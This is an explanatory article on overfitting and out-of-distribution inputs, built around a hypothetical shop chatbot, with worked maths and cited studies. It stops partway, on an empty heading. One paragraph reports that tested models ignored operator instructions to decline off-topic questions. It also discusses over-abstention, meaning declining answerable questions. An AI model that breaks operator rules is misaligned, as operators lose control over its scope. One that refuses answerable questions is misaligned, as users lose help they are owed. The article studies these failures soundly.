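# Overfitting and out-of-distribution behaviour: why models answer questions outside their training data instead of declining

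## Training data, new data and the option of declining

Machine learning builds a computer program, called a model, from examples instead of written-out rules. The model can go wrong in more than one way on inputs that were not among the examples. The best-known way is overfitting, when a model learns accidents of its particular examples as if they were the pattern behind them. A separate failure occurs with out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind the examples never covered. The model still answers, often fluently, but the answer has nothing to do with the question. A model can handle OOD inputs badly without having overfitted.

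A hypothetical shop wants an assistant for its website. It collects 1,000 customer questions, 600 about delivery, 250 about returns and 150 about opening hours, and pairs each with the right reply. A model trained on these pairs is right nearly every time a new customer asks how long delivery takes. But when somebody asks "Is the shop hiring?", the model replies with the opening hours, as none of the 1,000 questions were about jobs. A sensible assistant would have said that it could not help with that, and perhaps given the manager's phone number.

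Builders of real assistants have known about this problem for years. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with a personal-finance assistant that mistakes an out-of-scope question, meaning one outside its range, for one within it and sends an unrelated response. *HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) reports such questions in live chatbots, including a mattress retailer's. Experts had written 328 training questions for that chatbot, covering 21 things a customer might want. They included no out-of-scope examples because the supply of those is endless. During the pandemic, a customer asked how the shop would deliver in a lockdown, and all four chatbot platforms in the test classified this as a request to check a pincode (an Indian postcode). Of the 397 real messages in the mattress test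 set, 166 were out of scope, although that count includes messages in mixed languages or non-Latin script. The problem persists in newer software, and *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) uses the same retail data to test a newer method for a deployed system.

### How a model learns from examples

The simplest version of the shop's assistant picks one of three stored replies. It scores each reply by adding one number for every word in the message to a starting score, which is the same for every message. For example, "refund" might add 2.1 to the score for returns and subtract 0.4 from the score for delivery. The starting scores and the numbers for each word are adjustable, and they are the model's parameters. With a vocabulary of 2,000 words and three replies, there are 6,003 parameters. A neural network passes its input through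 many layers of such sums before it reaches the scores, and large ones have billions of parameters, but the last step is much the same.

That last step turns the scores (logits) into probabilities with a function called softmax. For three replies with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability of reply j is

exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)]

The softmax function raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works through an example with the scores 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. If these were the scores for delivery, returns and opening hours, the assistant would send the reply about returns.

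The 69 per cent is the returns reply's share when softmax divides all the probability among the three listed replies. None is left for "something else" unless a developer has added that option to the list. The probabilities also depend only on the differences between the scores, not on how high the scores are. Subtracting 10 from each score gives −9.0, −7.8 and −9.7, and softmax still produces 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. A message that fits none of the replies can therefore, in principle, produce the same 69 per cent as a message that fits the returns reply well.

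Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. The usual choice here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the customer was asking about returns, the loss is 0.37. If the question was about opening hours, the loss is 2.30. The loss grows without limit as the probability of the right answer approaches zero.

Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters. It calculates how fast the loss would change if each parameter moved a little, then moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times over the training examples. With softmax, the gradient for each score is the reply's probability, minus 1 if that reply is the one paired with the question in the training data. If that reply is "returns", the gradients for delivery, returns and opening hours are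 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10, so a step raises the score for returns and lowers the other two. Subtracting exactly those amounts from the scores would raise the probability of returns from 0.69 to about 0.78. The procedure favours the reply in the training data whether or not it is relevant or true.

### New data from the same source

A low loss on the 1,000 training questions proves little, since a model with enough parameters could store them. The shop therefore keeps some questions out of training as a test set and measures the model's error on those. A model generalises to the extent that it does well on examples it did not train on. The *Generalization* chapter of Dive into Deep Learning defines the generalisation error as the expected loss over an endless stream of further examples from the same source. The test set can only estimate this error.

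The textbook compares two students before an exam. One has a poor memory but picks up patterns, and gets about 90 per cent on both old and new questions. The other has memorised the past papers and might freeze at a question she has not seen. The analogy fails here because a network computes scores for any input, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

Training and test examples come from the same source when they are independent draws from one probability distribution over questions and their answers. In the shop's training distribution, about 60 per cent of questions are about delivery, 25 per cent about returns, 15 per cent about opening hours, and none or next to none about jobs. *Dive into Deep Learning* states that unless we assume new data follows the same distribution, or make another assumption in its place, we can't conclude anything about how the model will do. Salehi, Mirzaei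 and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-set assumption. When it doesn't hold, a model that fails to recognise an unfamiliar kind of input labels it as one of the kinds it was trained on, sometimes with misleading confidence.

An ordinary test would miss this problem. A test set made of the shop's old questions contains no job questions, so the assistant could score 98 per cent on it and still send every job applicant the opening hours. Larson and colleagues trained several classifiers on 150 kinds of question, with 100 examples of each, plus 100 out-of-scope examples in a category of their own. BERT, a neural network for text, put 96.9 per cent of the in-scope test questions in the right category but recognised only 40.3 per cent of the out-of-scope ones. These figures are from 2019 and newer models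 should do better, but the gap is a reason not to judge how a system handles strange questions by its accuracy on ordinary ones.

### Language models

A language model makes the same sort of choice repeatedly. Its possible outputs are tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Softmax gives each token a probability of coming next, and the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the parameters to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and the model acquires grammar, facts and styles of writing. Fine-tuning then adjusts those parameters further on a smaller set of examples, chosen for a task or a manner of answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence that starts with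 examples of instructions with good replies, then uses human feedback on the model's replies, and then rewards answers that a program can check. If the shop fine-tuned a pretrained model on its 1,000 questions, the assistant would write its own sentences instead of fetching one of three.

Unlike the three-reply classifier in the hiring problem, a language model can decline, since "I have no information about jobs" is a string of tokens like any other. The lack of an output for declining therefore cannot fully explain why an assistant that writes its own replies answers instead of declining. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, found no research on how much pretraining contributes to a model's readiness to decline.

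### Four kinds of new question

"New question" covers several situations that call for different responses. The shop could meet all of these in one afternoon.

| Situation | Example | What the model lacks | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| New question of a trained kind | "How many days till a lamp gets here?" | Nothing; only the wording is new | Answer |
| Familiar kind of question, unknown facts | "When does the Mill Road branch open?" (the branch is newer than the training data) | The fact | Decline |
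| Kind of question never trained on | "Is the shop hiring?" | Any example of such a question with its answer | Decline, or pass the customer to a person |
| No answer exists, or information is missing | "When will my parcel come?" (no order number) | Something only the customer, or nobody, can supply | Point out what is missing |

Overfitting concerns the question about the lamp. A model that has fitted the incidental wording of its 1,000 examples may fail when this answerable question is phrased differently. Declining to answer it would also be a fault, known as over-abstention. In the other situations, a definite answer can only be a guess, however well the model fits its training distribution.

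Unfamiliar questions, those with a familiar form and unknown facts, are treacherous because the form gives no warning. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built matched pairs to isolate the difference. One asks who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*; its twin asks the same about *Starlight Reverie*, an invented title. (Strictly, an invented novel has no author, so the example sits close to the unanswerable questions, but for the model the difficulty is the same: training gave it nothing on the subject.)

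"Is the shop hiring?" is a simple question by comparison. Any member of staff could answer it, but the training examples don't cover hiring. The boundary of the training data is less sharp for a fine-tuned language model, because pretraining covers much that fine-tuning leaves out. The model might use general knowledge to correctly answer a customer who asks whether wool shrinks in a hot wash, and declining would deprive the customer of that answer. But general text doesn't include this shop's current vacancies.

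Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight. Other questions have no known answer, however much detail the user adds, and the model should say so. Their benchmark also includes questions with false premises, matters of opinion, and events later than the training data. The models they tested declined almost every time on one set of known unknowns and almost never on one medical set. Those models now have successors, but the spread is reason to doubt that declining is a single skill that a model either has or lacks.

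### Abstention and refusal on policy grounds

A model can also turn down a request that it is able to fulfil. Kirichenko and colleagues use "abstention" to mean not answering directly, for example by admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what makes the question unanswerable. They distinguish this from refusal on grounds of policy, safety or copyright. A model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock, for instance, may have the full instructions and lack only permission to give them. Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for any refusal to answer, and sort the reasons into the query, the model's knowledge and human values. The narrower sense is the useful one here. OpenAI (2025) draws a similar line in its published rules for model behaviour. The rules prescribe expressing uncertainty as one guard against the model's own errors, and reserve refusal or a safe partial answer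 for certain categories of instruction.

Refusing harmful requests and declining for lack of information are partly linked inside a network. Itai and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which declined all the harmful requests in their test set but not all the questions that were ambiguous or about invented subjects. When they altered the internal activity associated with one reason for declining, the rate of declining for the other reasons changed too. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might therefore also change how it responds to questions it lacks the information to answer, though the experiment did not test that.

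A question can be off-topic for a general-purpose model's assigned task but still be covered by its training data. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave language models written instructions for a single task, then asked them general-knowledge exam questions that the instructions told them to decline. Llama-3.3 (70B), Qwen-3 (235B) and Gemma-3 (27B) failed to decline an average of 12.24 per cent of the plainly off-topic questions, ranging from about 30 per cent for Llama to under 1 per cent for Qwen. The models may well have been able to answer many of these questions correctly, in which case they broke a rule without inventing anything. The shop's assistant, by contrast, has neither a rule about job questions nor the information to answer them.

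### What declining requires

The assistant will answer the hiring question with "I can't help with that" only if four conditions hold. The model must be able to produce that reply. Something in the network's computation must differ between questions it can answer and questions it cannot, or no rule could separate them. Training must link that difference to declining, through examples or rewards that favour "I don't know" on the questions it cannot answer. Finally, scorers must not give more credit for a lucky guess than they deduct for a wrong one, or the scoring will favour guessing.

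The model can't learn to decline from the shop's 1,000 questions, because every one came with an answer and declining would never have lowered the loss during gradient descent. Larger models train on far more varied material, and some of them do decline, though inconsistently. The remaining questions are why training so often leaves one or more of these conditions unmet, and which of them developers can fix without making the model decline questions it could have answered.

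## Overfitting: fitting the noise instead of the signal

The simplest version of the shop's assistant has 6,003 parameters and only 1,000 training questions. Suppose four customers mentioned a birthday, and all four happened to be asking about returns. Gradient descent then raises the number that "birthday" adds to the score for returns, because this lowers the loss on those four questions. The next customer writes "Will it get here before her birthday?" and receives the returns policy. Birthdays have no general connection with returns, so another 1,000 questions would probably not show the same pattern.

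The signal in a set of data is the part that recurs in new data from the same source, and the noise is the rest. A model overfits when it fits the noise in its training sample, which increases its error on new data. The opposite fault is underfitting, when a model is too rigid to capture the signal and does badly on both the training sample and new data. An assistant that sent everybody the delivery reply would underfit, and it would be right about 60 per cent of the time on both.

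Most models do a little worse on new data than on their training data, so a small gap does not show that a model has overfitted. The test is whether a different model, or the same one with less training, would have done better on new data after learning from the same sample.

### A line and a cubic through four points

In an example small enough to work by hand, the true rule is y = x, and each recorded value of y is either 1 too high or 1 too low. The sample has four points. The last three rows of the table are inputs outside the sample.

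| x | True value | Noise | Recorded y | Line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 3 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | – | – | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | – | – | 3 | −11 |

Least squares picks the line with the lowest mean squared error on the four points. Both x and y average 1.5. The products of each point's x and y differences from 1.5 add up to 3, and the squared x differences add up to 5, so the slope is 3/5, or 0.6. The line must pass through (1.5, 1.5), so its formula is y = 0.6 + 0.6x. Its squared errors on the sample are 0.16, 1.44, 1.44 and 0.16, which average 0.8.

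A cubic has four adjustable coefficients. Exactly one cubic, 1 − (17/3)x + 6x² − (4/3)x³, passes through these four points, so its training error is zero.

The cubic has the lower training error, but at x = 0.5 and x = 2.5 it differs from the true rule by 1.0, while the line differs by 0.4. Noise makes the sample points zigzag, so the cubic has to swing up and down between them to pass through them, and the true rule has no such swings. Noise also moves the line's slope away from its true value of 1, but the line has too few coefficients to follow the zigzag.

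At x = 4, beyond the end of the sample, the line gives 3 and the cubic gives −11. Neither can return "unknown", because each is a formula that turns any number into another number, and nothing in the output distinguishes a sound prediction from an absurd one. (Neural networks extrapolate in their own way, and whether an error outside the range of the training data counts as overfitting at all is a separate question.)

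### Noise variance, bias and variance

One unlucky sample might give a false picture of the two models. Suppose instead that each noise value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others. There are then 16 equally likely samples, each with its own line and its own cubic. At any chosen x, the squared error on a new recorded value, averaged over the samples and over the new value's own noise, splits into three parts:

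expected squared error = noise variance + (average prediction − true value)² + variance of the predictions

The bias is the distance between the average prediction over the 16 samples and the true value. The variance measures how far the predictions scatter around that average across samples. The other terms average to zero because the new noise is independent of the training sample and has mean zero, and the predictions' deviations from their average also have mean zero.

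The noise variance here is 1, and no model can remove it. The true rule is a line, and every line is also a cubic with two coefficients set to zero, so both models have zero bias and differ only in variance. At x = 0.5, the cubic's prediction is a weighted sum of the four recorded values, with weights 0.3125, 0.9375, −0.3125 and 0.0625. Its variance is the sum of the squared weights, 1.08. The line's weights are 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and −0.05, which give a variance of 0.45.

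To see bias at work takes a cruder model, one that ignores x and always predicts the mean of the recorded values.

| At x = 0.5 | Constant | Line | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared bias | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.08 |
| Expected squared error | 2.25 | 1.45 | 2.08 |

The constant underfits and the cubic overfits, yet on the original sample both miss by 1.0 at x = 0.5. More data would reduce the cubic's variance but not the constant's bias. With 100 readings at each of the four x values, averaging would cut the noise variance at each value from 1 to 0.01, and the cubic's variance at x = 0.5 would drop to about 0.01. Whether a model overfits therefore depends on the amount of data, and a cubic that is a poor choice for four readings can be harmless with 400.

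The weights also explain why the cubic predicts −11 at x = 4. Its weights there are −1, 4, −6 and 4, so its prediction has a variance of 69, compared with 1.5 for the line. The original sample is one of the two worst of the 16 for the cubic at that point, because every noise value pushes the prediction down, together moving it from 4 to −11. A typical error would be about 8.

### Noise that is not random

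Now suppose the true rule is y = x + cos(πx), a line with a wave on top, and every recorded value is exact. At the four sample points the cosine is 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the sample is again 1, 0, 3 and 2, and the fitted line and cubic are the same as before. At 0.5 and 2.5, where the cosine is zero, the cubic misses the true value by 1.0 and the line by 0.4, so the cubic can do worse than the line even when the data contain no random error.

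Deterministic noise is the part of a true rule that is too complex for a given kind of model to represent, so it counts as noise only for models with that limitation. A cubic cannot follow an endless wave, for example, and forcing one through four points of the wave does the same damage as forcing it through four measurement errors. Unlike random noise, deterministic noise recurs in new data. In repeated measurements at x = 1, random noise would give 0 about half the time and 2 otherwise, while the wave would give 0 every time.

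The shop's training data has some of this too. "I don't want a refund, I want my lamp" is a delivery question, but the simplest assistant adds up one number per word, so it cannot represent how "don't" changes the meaning of "refund". It can still fit this example by raising the number that "lamp" adds to the delivery score, but then a customer who wants to return a lamp may get a reply about delivery.

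### Finding overfitting with held-out data

Fitting the noise lowers the training error, so developers check for overfitting by measuring the error on held-out data, such as the shop's test set. If the training uses only the points at x = 0, 1 and 2, the best-fitting line is 1/3 + x, and the parabola 1 − 3x + 2x² fits the points perfectly. At the held-out point x = 3, the recorded value is 2, while the line predicts 3.3 and the parabola predicts 10.

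Holding out each of the four points in turn and averaging the squared errors gives 2.4 for the line and 35.6 for the parabola. This is a form of cross-validation, which is useful when data are scarce. When data are plentiful, developers set aside one validation set and track the error on it during training. The standard sign of overfitting is that the validation error rises while the training error keeps falling.

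The check has two weaknesses. A developer who tries 200 settings and keeps the one with the lowest validation error has partly fitted the validation set's noise, so an unbiased final estimate needs a separate test set that played no part in the choice. Held-out data also have the same gaps as the training data, so they can expose the cubic's swings between 0 and 3 but can't test its prediction at x = 4.

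### Regularisation and early stopping

One cure for overfitting is a simpler model. Another is regularisation, which keeps the flexible model but penalises the use of the parts that mostly follow noise. The cubic above equals the fitted line plus c times a wiggle, where c is −0.4 and the wiggle's values at the four points are −1, 3, −3 and 1. The sum of squared errors on the sample is 20(c + 0.4)², which is zero at c = −0.4. Adding a penalty of 20c² to this sum moves the minimum to c = −0.2, which halves the wiggle.

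The training error rises from 0 to 0.2, and the errors at x = 0.5 and x = 2.5 shrink from 1.0 to 0.3. That is slightly better than the line's 0.4, but only by luck, since the line does better over all 16 samples. The penalty helps a good deal inside the range of the data, but outside it, at x = 4, the penalised cubic still wrongly predicts −4, with no sign that the prediction is doubtful.

Weight decay, a form of regularisation common in neural networks, penalises the sum of the squares of all the parameters. A stronger penalty reduces variance but adds bias if the true rule has sharp bends. Developers usually choose the strength by trying several values on validation data.

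Early stopping, which means ending training when the validation error starts to rise, has a similar effect without a penalty. If gradient descent starts from the fitted line, with c at 0, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to −0.4, then c is about −0.21 after seven steps, which gives nearly the same curve as the penalty did. After 44 steps the model has fitted 99 per cent of the wiggle. Early stopping works when gradient descent fits the signal faster than the noise, which is common but not guaranteed.

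Two other methods change how the network trains. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal values at each step, so that no prediction depends too heavily on any one of them. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as an image cropped differently or a delivery question with the word "birthday" added or removed.

### Networks that fit random labels

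Large neural networks with zero training error often haven't overfitted badly, despite what the four-point example suggests. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained several networks on the images with their true labels, then again with every label replaced by a random one, which left no pattern linking images to labels for the networks to learn. The table gives the results without weight decay or data augmentation.

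| Network | Labels | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (1.6 million parameters) | True | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception | Random | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet (1.4 million) | True | 100.0 | 76.07 |
| Small AlexNet | Random | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network, three hidden layers (1.7 million) | True | 100.0 | 52.39 |
| Plain network | Random | 100.0 | 10.48 |

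Guessing at random would score 10 per cent. All six runs fitted the training set almost perfectly, but their test accuracy ranged from worthless to good, so such a close fit doesn't show whether a model will generalise. The parameter count, the training procedure and its settings were the same for the true and the random labels, so none of these can by itself explain why a model trained on true labels generalised and one trained on random labels did not.

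Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, using random labels, and it still reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy. Before this work, a natural defence of large networks was that training could reach only a small, well-behaved part of what they could represent, but a network limited in that way should have failed to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10 images, cropped as in their experiments, that is about 102,000 weights, a small fraction of the number in the networks they tested.

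Regularisation helped but was not essential. With weight decay and random cropping, the small Inception network scored 89.05 per cent instead of 85.75. The effect was much larger on ImageNet, where test accuracy was 59.8 per cent with no regularisation and 77.8 per cent with all of it. The unregularised ImageNet network had peaked at 63.2 per cent earlier in training, then lost more than three points as training continued. This is textbook harmful overfitting, though the peak slightly overstates the network's accuracy because it was the best of many readings on the same test images.

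Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain what this means for the classical theory of learning. In that theory, a class of models, such as all straight lines, has a capacity, which is roughly how well the class can fit arbitrary labels. The number of parameters is a poor measure of capacity, since the curves sin(αx) have one parameter but unlimited capacity. If the capacity is small compared with the number of examples, then training error is probably close to the error on new data. This guarantee covers only low-capacity classes. It does not predict that a model from a high-capacity class will do badly, although generations of students learned to expect that.

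The guarantee cannot cover a perfect fit to noisy labels. If a tenth of all labels are wrong at random, even the best possible model disagrees with about a tenth of new labels. A model that fits its training labels perfectly has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and its error on new labels is at least ten percentage points, however much data it trains on.

### Double descent

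*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) combined the old expectation and the new results in one curve. As capacity grows, the error on new data falls while the model picks up signal, then rises as it picks up noise, forming the familiar U shape. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly. Beyond that point, the error falls again, sometimes below the lowest point of the U. The paper named this pattern double descent and reported it for neural networks and for methods built from decision trees.

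The cubic is exactly at the threshold because it has four coefficients for four points. Only one cubic passes through all four, so it has to fit the noise, however much that distorts its shape. Infinitely many polynomials with 50 coefficients pass through the same points, some of them much smoother, and the result depends on which one the training procedure picks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the second descent in a similar way, arguing that variance can explode at the threshold and fall again beyond it if training favours smooth solutions or ones with small parameters. Error can still be decomposed into bias and variance, but the assumption that variance always grows with model size was wrong.

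Mathematicians can derive the whole curve for linear regression and a few related models, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a complete theory for deep networks as still missing. Some researchers also dispute the curve's shape. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Curth and others which found that, for several of the non-neural methods, the curve becomes an ordinary U under a better measure of capacity. That criticism does not cover deep learning. Larger models are not always better, because the second descent depends on the data and on which of the perfect fits training produces.

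### When fitting the noise does little harm

A model can fit all the noise and still predict well. For example, adding a narrow spike to the line 0.6 + 0.6x at each of the four training points, with heights 0.4, −1.2, 1.2 and −0.4, reduces the training error to zero. If each spike vanishes within a hundredth of a unit, the predictions at 0.5 and 2.5 are still 0.9 and 2.1, the same as the plain line's. The noise distorts predictions only for new inputs within a hundredth of a unit of a training point.

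This is usually called benign overfitting. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" because overfitting already implies worse predictions, as it does under the definition used here.

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when ordinary training produces something equivalent to a network with spikes, for linear models with more parameters than examples. Many parameter settings fit the data perfectly in such models, and they studied the one with the smallest sum of squared parameters. The inputs should vary a lot in a few directions, which carry the signal. They must also vary slightly in very many other directions, far more than there are examples. Each training example then has its own pattern of small variations, which the model can use to absorb that example's label noise. A new example has a different pattern, so the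 absorbed noise has little effect on its prediction.

Apart from constant factors, the noise adds this much to the expected error:

noise variance × (k/n + n/R)

Here n is the number of examples, k is the number of important directions, and R is the effective number of unimportant ones, which equals their count if they all have the same variance. With 1,000 examples, 10 important directions and 100,000 unimportant ones of equal variance, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.01, so fitting the noise perfectly adds very little prediction error. With only 10,000 unimportant directions, the second term is ten times larger. The unimportant directions must also have little variance in total, or they would distort the signal as well. If each of the 100,000 had a variance of 0.0001, against 1 for the important directions, their total would be 10, which is small enough. At 0.1 each, the total would be 10,000,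 and Bartlett and colleagues could no longer guarantee good predictions.

These conditions are narrower than the phrase "benign overfitting" suggests. They apply to linear regression and to one way of choosing among perfect fits, which is a natural choice because gradient descent reaches the same fit when all parameters start at zero. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies other ways of measuring the size of the parameters and finds that the outcome can differ sharply between bell-curve data and data with other distributions. The results also cover only new inputs from the same source as the training data, and the spiked line still gives 3 at x = 4.

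A popular explanation of why deep networks generalise is that training picks the simplest of the models that fit the data perfectly, and simple models generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorem links low error on new data to the simplicity of a class of models, and no theorem does the same for an individual model. Zhang and colleagues had already found a case that does not fit this explanation well. On a set of handwritten digits, a linear method that fitted the training labels exactly had a test error of 1.2 per cent. Transforming the images in a standard way reduced the error to 0.6 per cent but increased the size of the solution, the supposed measure of its complexity, from about 220 to 390. Researchers still cannot fully explain why large networks so often generalise from a perfect fit.

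### Confidence that outgrows accuracy

A classifier's probabilities can overfit while its answers continue to improve. This happens because cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the right answer approaches 1, so gradient descent keeps raising that probability even after the network gets every training example right.

The shop's scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 gave the returns reply a probability of 0.69. Suppose many training questions have these scores and all of them are about returns. Doubling every score keeps the replies in the same order but raises the probability of the returns reply to 0.90, and tripling raises it to 0.97. Now suppose that ten new questions have the same original scores, but seven are about returns and three are about opening hours.

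| Scores multiplied by | Probability of returns | Average training loss | Accuracy on new questions | Average loss on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 70% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 70% | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 70% | 1.74 |

The original model was well calibrated, meaning its confidence matched its share of right answers. Further training on these examples would widen the gaps between its scores and raise its confidence to 97 per cent, but it would still be right only 70 per cent of the time, so measuring accuracy alone would not reveal the change.

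Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of image, and tracked its loss and error on test images. Late in training the test loss rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting, while the share of wrong answers fell from 29 to 27 per cent. A developer who kept training to gain those two points of accuracy would have ended up with an overconfident model.

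Larger networks, and those with less weight decay, were usually worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay kept improving calibration well after accuracy had peaked. Guo and colleagues suggested that large networks that appear immune to overfitting may still overfit in their probabilities, though they did not claim to have shown cause and effect. This reconciles their result with the random-label experiments, which measured accuracy.

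Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a single number chosen using held-out data. In the shop's example, dividing the tripled scores by 3 restores the 0.69. The scores stay in the same order, so no answer changes. But they assumed that the held-out data came from the same source as the questions the model would later be asked, so the correction isn't guaranteed to work for a question about jobs.

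The finding is nearly a decade old and does not hold for every network built since. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some newer model families stayed fairly well calibrated even as the data drifted away from the training distribution, and that their loss of accuracy was probably the bigger problem. Overfitting the loss can make a network confident in wrong answers, but the extent depends on the network's design and training.

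### Memorisation in language models

Overfitting is harder to identify in a language model because developers sometimes want the model to memorise. A model that completes "The capital of France is" has retained something from its training data, and so has one that recites a stranger's order number. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) distinguish generalisation from unintended memorisation. Generalisation is what a model has learned about the process that produces text in general, and unintended memorisation is what it has retained about a particular training set beyond that.

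They measure both in bits, through compression. A model that gives a text the probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits, so it needs fewer bits for text it predicts well. They compare the trained model with a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more text, which represents general knowledge of the language. If the reference model needs 60 bits for a sentence containing a customer's order number and the trained model needs 12, the trained model has memorised 48 bits of that sentence. For "Delivery takes three to five working days", both might need 15 bits, and the unintended memorisation would be zero even if the sentence appeared in the training data.

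A model can reproduce training text without having memorised it, just as it can correctly answer a sum it never trained on. Morris and colleagues gave models the first half of training passages and checked whether they completed the rest word for word. After training on very small sets, the models completed every passage. After training on large sets without duplicates, they completed some, but hardly more often than passages outside the training data, so generalisation accounted for nearly all of these successes.

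To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. The models stored everything up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter, however many sequences they trained on. At that limit, a model with a million parameters could hold roughly 5,000 such sequences. The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same procedure with its own models and got about 0.8 bits per parameter. It described its values as amounts the models had stored, not as upper bounds.

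With real text, a model that had room for its whole training set mostly memorised it. Error on new text grew as the training set approached the model's capacity, then dropped quickly once the training set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that this double descent occurs because a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages, which amounts to learning general patterns.

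Pretraining is far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of the size of the text, although this estimate extrapolates from much smaller models. The calculation only rules out memorising most of the text, so the model may still memorise unusual or often-repeated passages.

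In fine-tuning, though, a lack of space is unlikely to stop the model from memorising the shop's 1,000 replies if it goes over them many times. At 50 tokens each, the replies contain at most about 830,000 bits, even if every token were picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. A model with a billion parameters has room for 800 million bits at the lower of the two estimates. Pretraining will already have used much of that room, but gradient descent can overwrite what is there. Morris and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so their results do not show how many passes over a small set a pretrained model can take before it gets worse at answering new questions. The shop would have to test this on its own held-out questions. It would also have to choose between tracking the loss and tracking the share of right replies, because the assistant's confidence may keep rising after its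 replies stop improving.

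## How narrow training produces plausible but irrelevant answers

A shop's assistant, trained on 1,000 questions about delivery, returns and opening hours, sends the opening hours to somebody who asks about jobs. This can happen even if every step of training works. None of the training examples shows the assistant declining to answer, and the loss measures only how well the model tells the three topics apart. The question about jobs shares words with the questions about opening hours, so the model replies with the opening hours.

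### No example of declining

The simplest assistant cannot decline, because declining is not one of its three outputs. Many early systems for answering questions about pictures had the same limitation, because they chose from a fixed list of frequent answers such as "yes" and "2". Ray, Christie and colleagues pointed out in *Question Relevance in VQA* (2016) that these systems did not check whether a question was related to the picture. One of their examples was "What is the capital of Argentina?" An ordinary photograph does not show the answer, but a system with a fixed list would still choose one from that list.

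A language model can write "Sorry, I can't help with that", but fine-tuning on the shop's questions makes this less likely. Suppose a customer asks about delivery, and the model starts its reply with "We" with probability 0.5, "Delivery" with 0.2 and "Sorry" with 0.3. The reply in the training data starts with "We". By the rule given earlier, the gradients for the three scores are −0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Subtracting them from the scores lowers the probability of "Sorry" from 0.30 to 0.18, and a second step lowers it to 0.13. Softmax never outputs zero, so the gradient for "Sorry" stays positive and each further example lowers its score a little more.

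A polite refusal might also begin with "We", like the reply in the training data. Training then raises the probability of "We" but lowers the probability of the refusal's first word that differs from that reply.

Lowering the score for "Sorry" is right for a delivery question, because the shop has an answer. But the model uses the same parameters to compute that score after any message, so a change made for delivery questions can carry over to a question about jobs. *R-Tuning* (2023) was early to argue that a model trained only on correct answers learns to guess instead of answering "I don't know".

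### Boundaries between the trained kinds, but not around them

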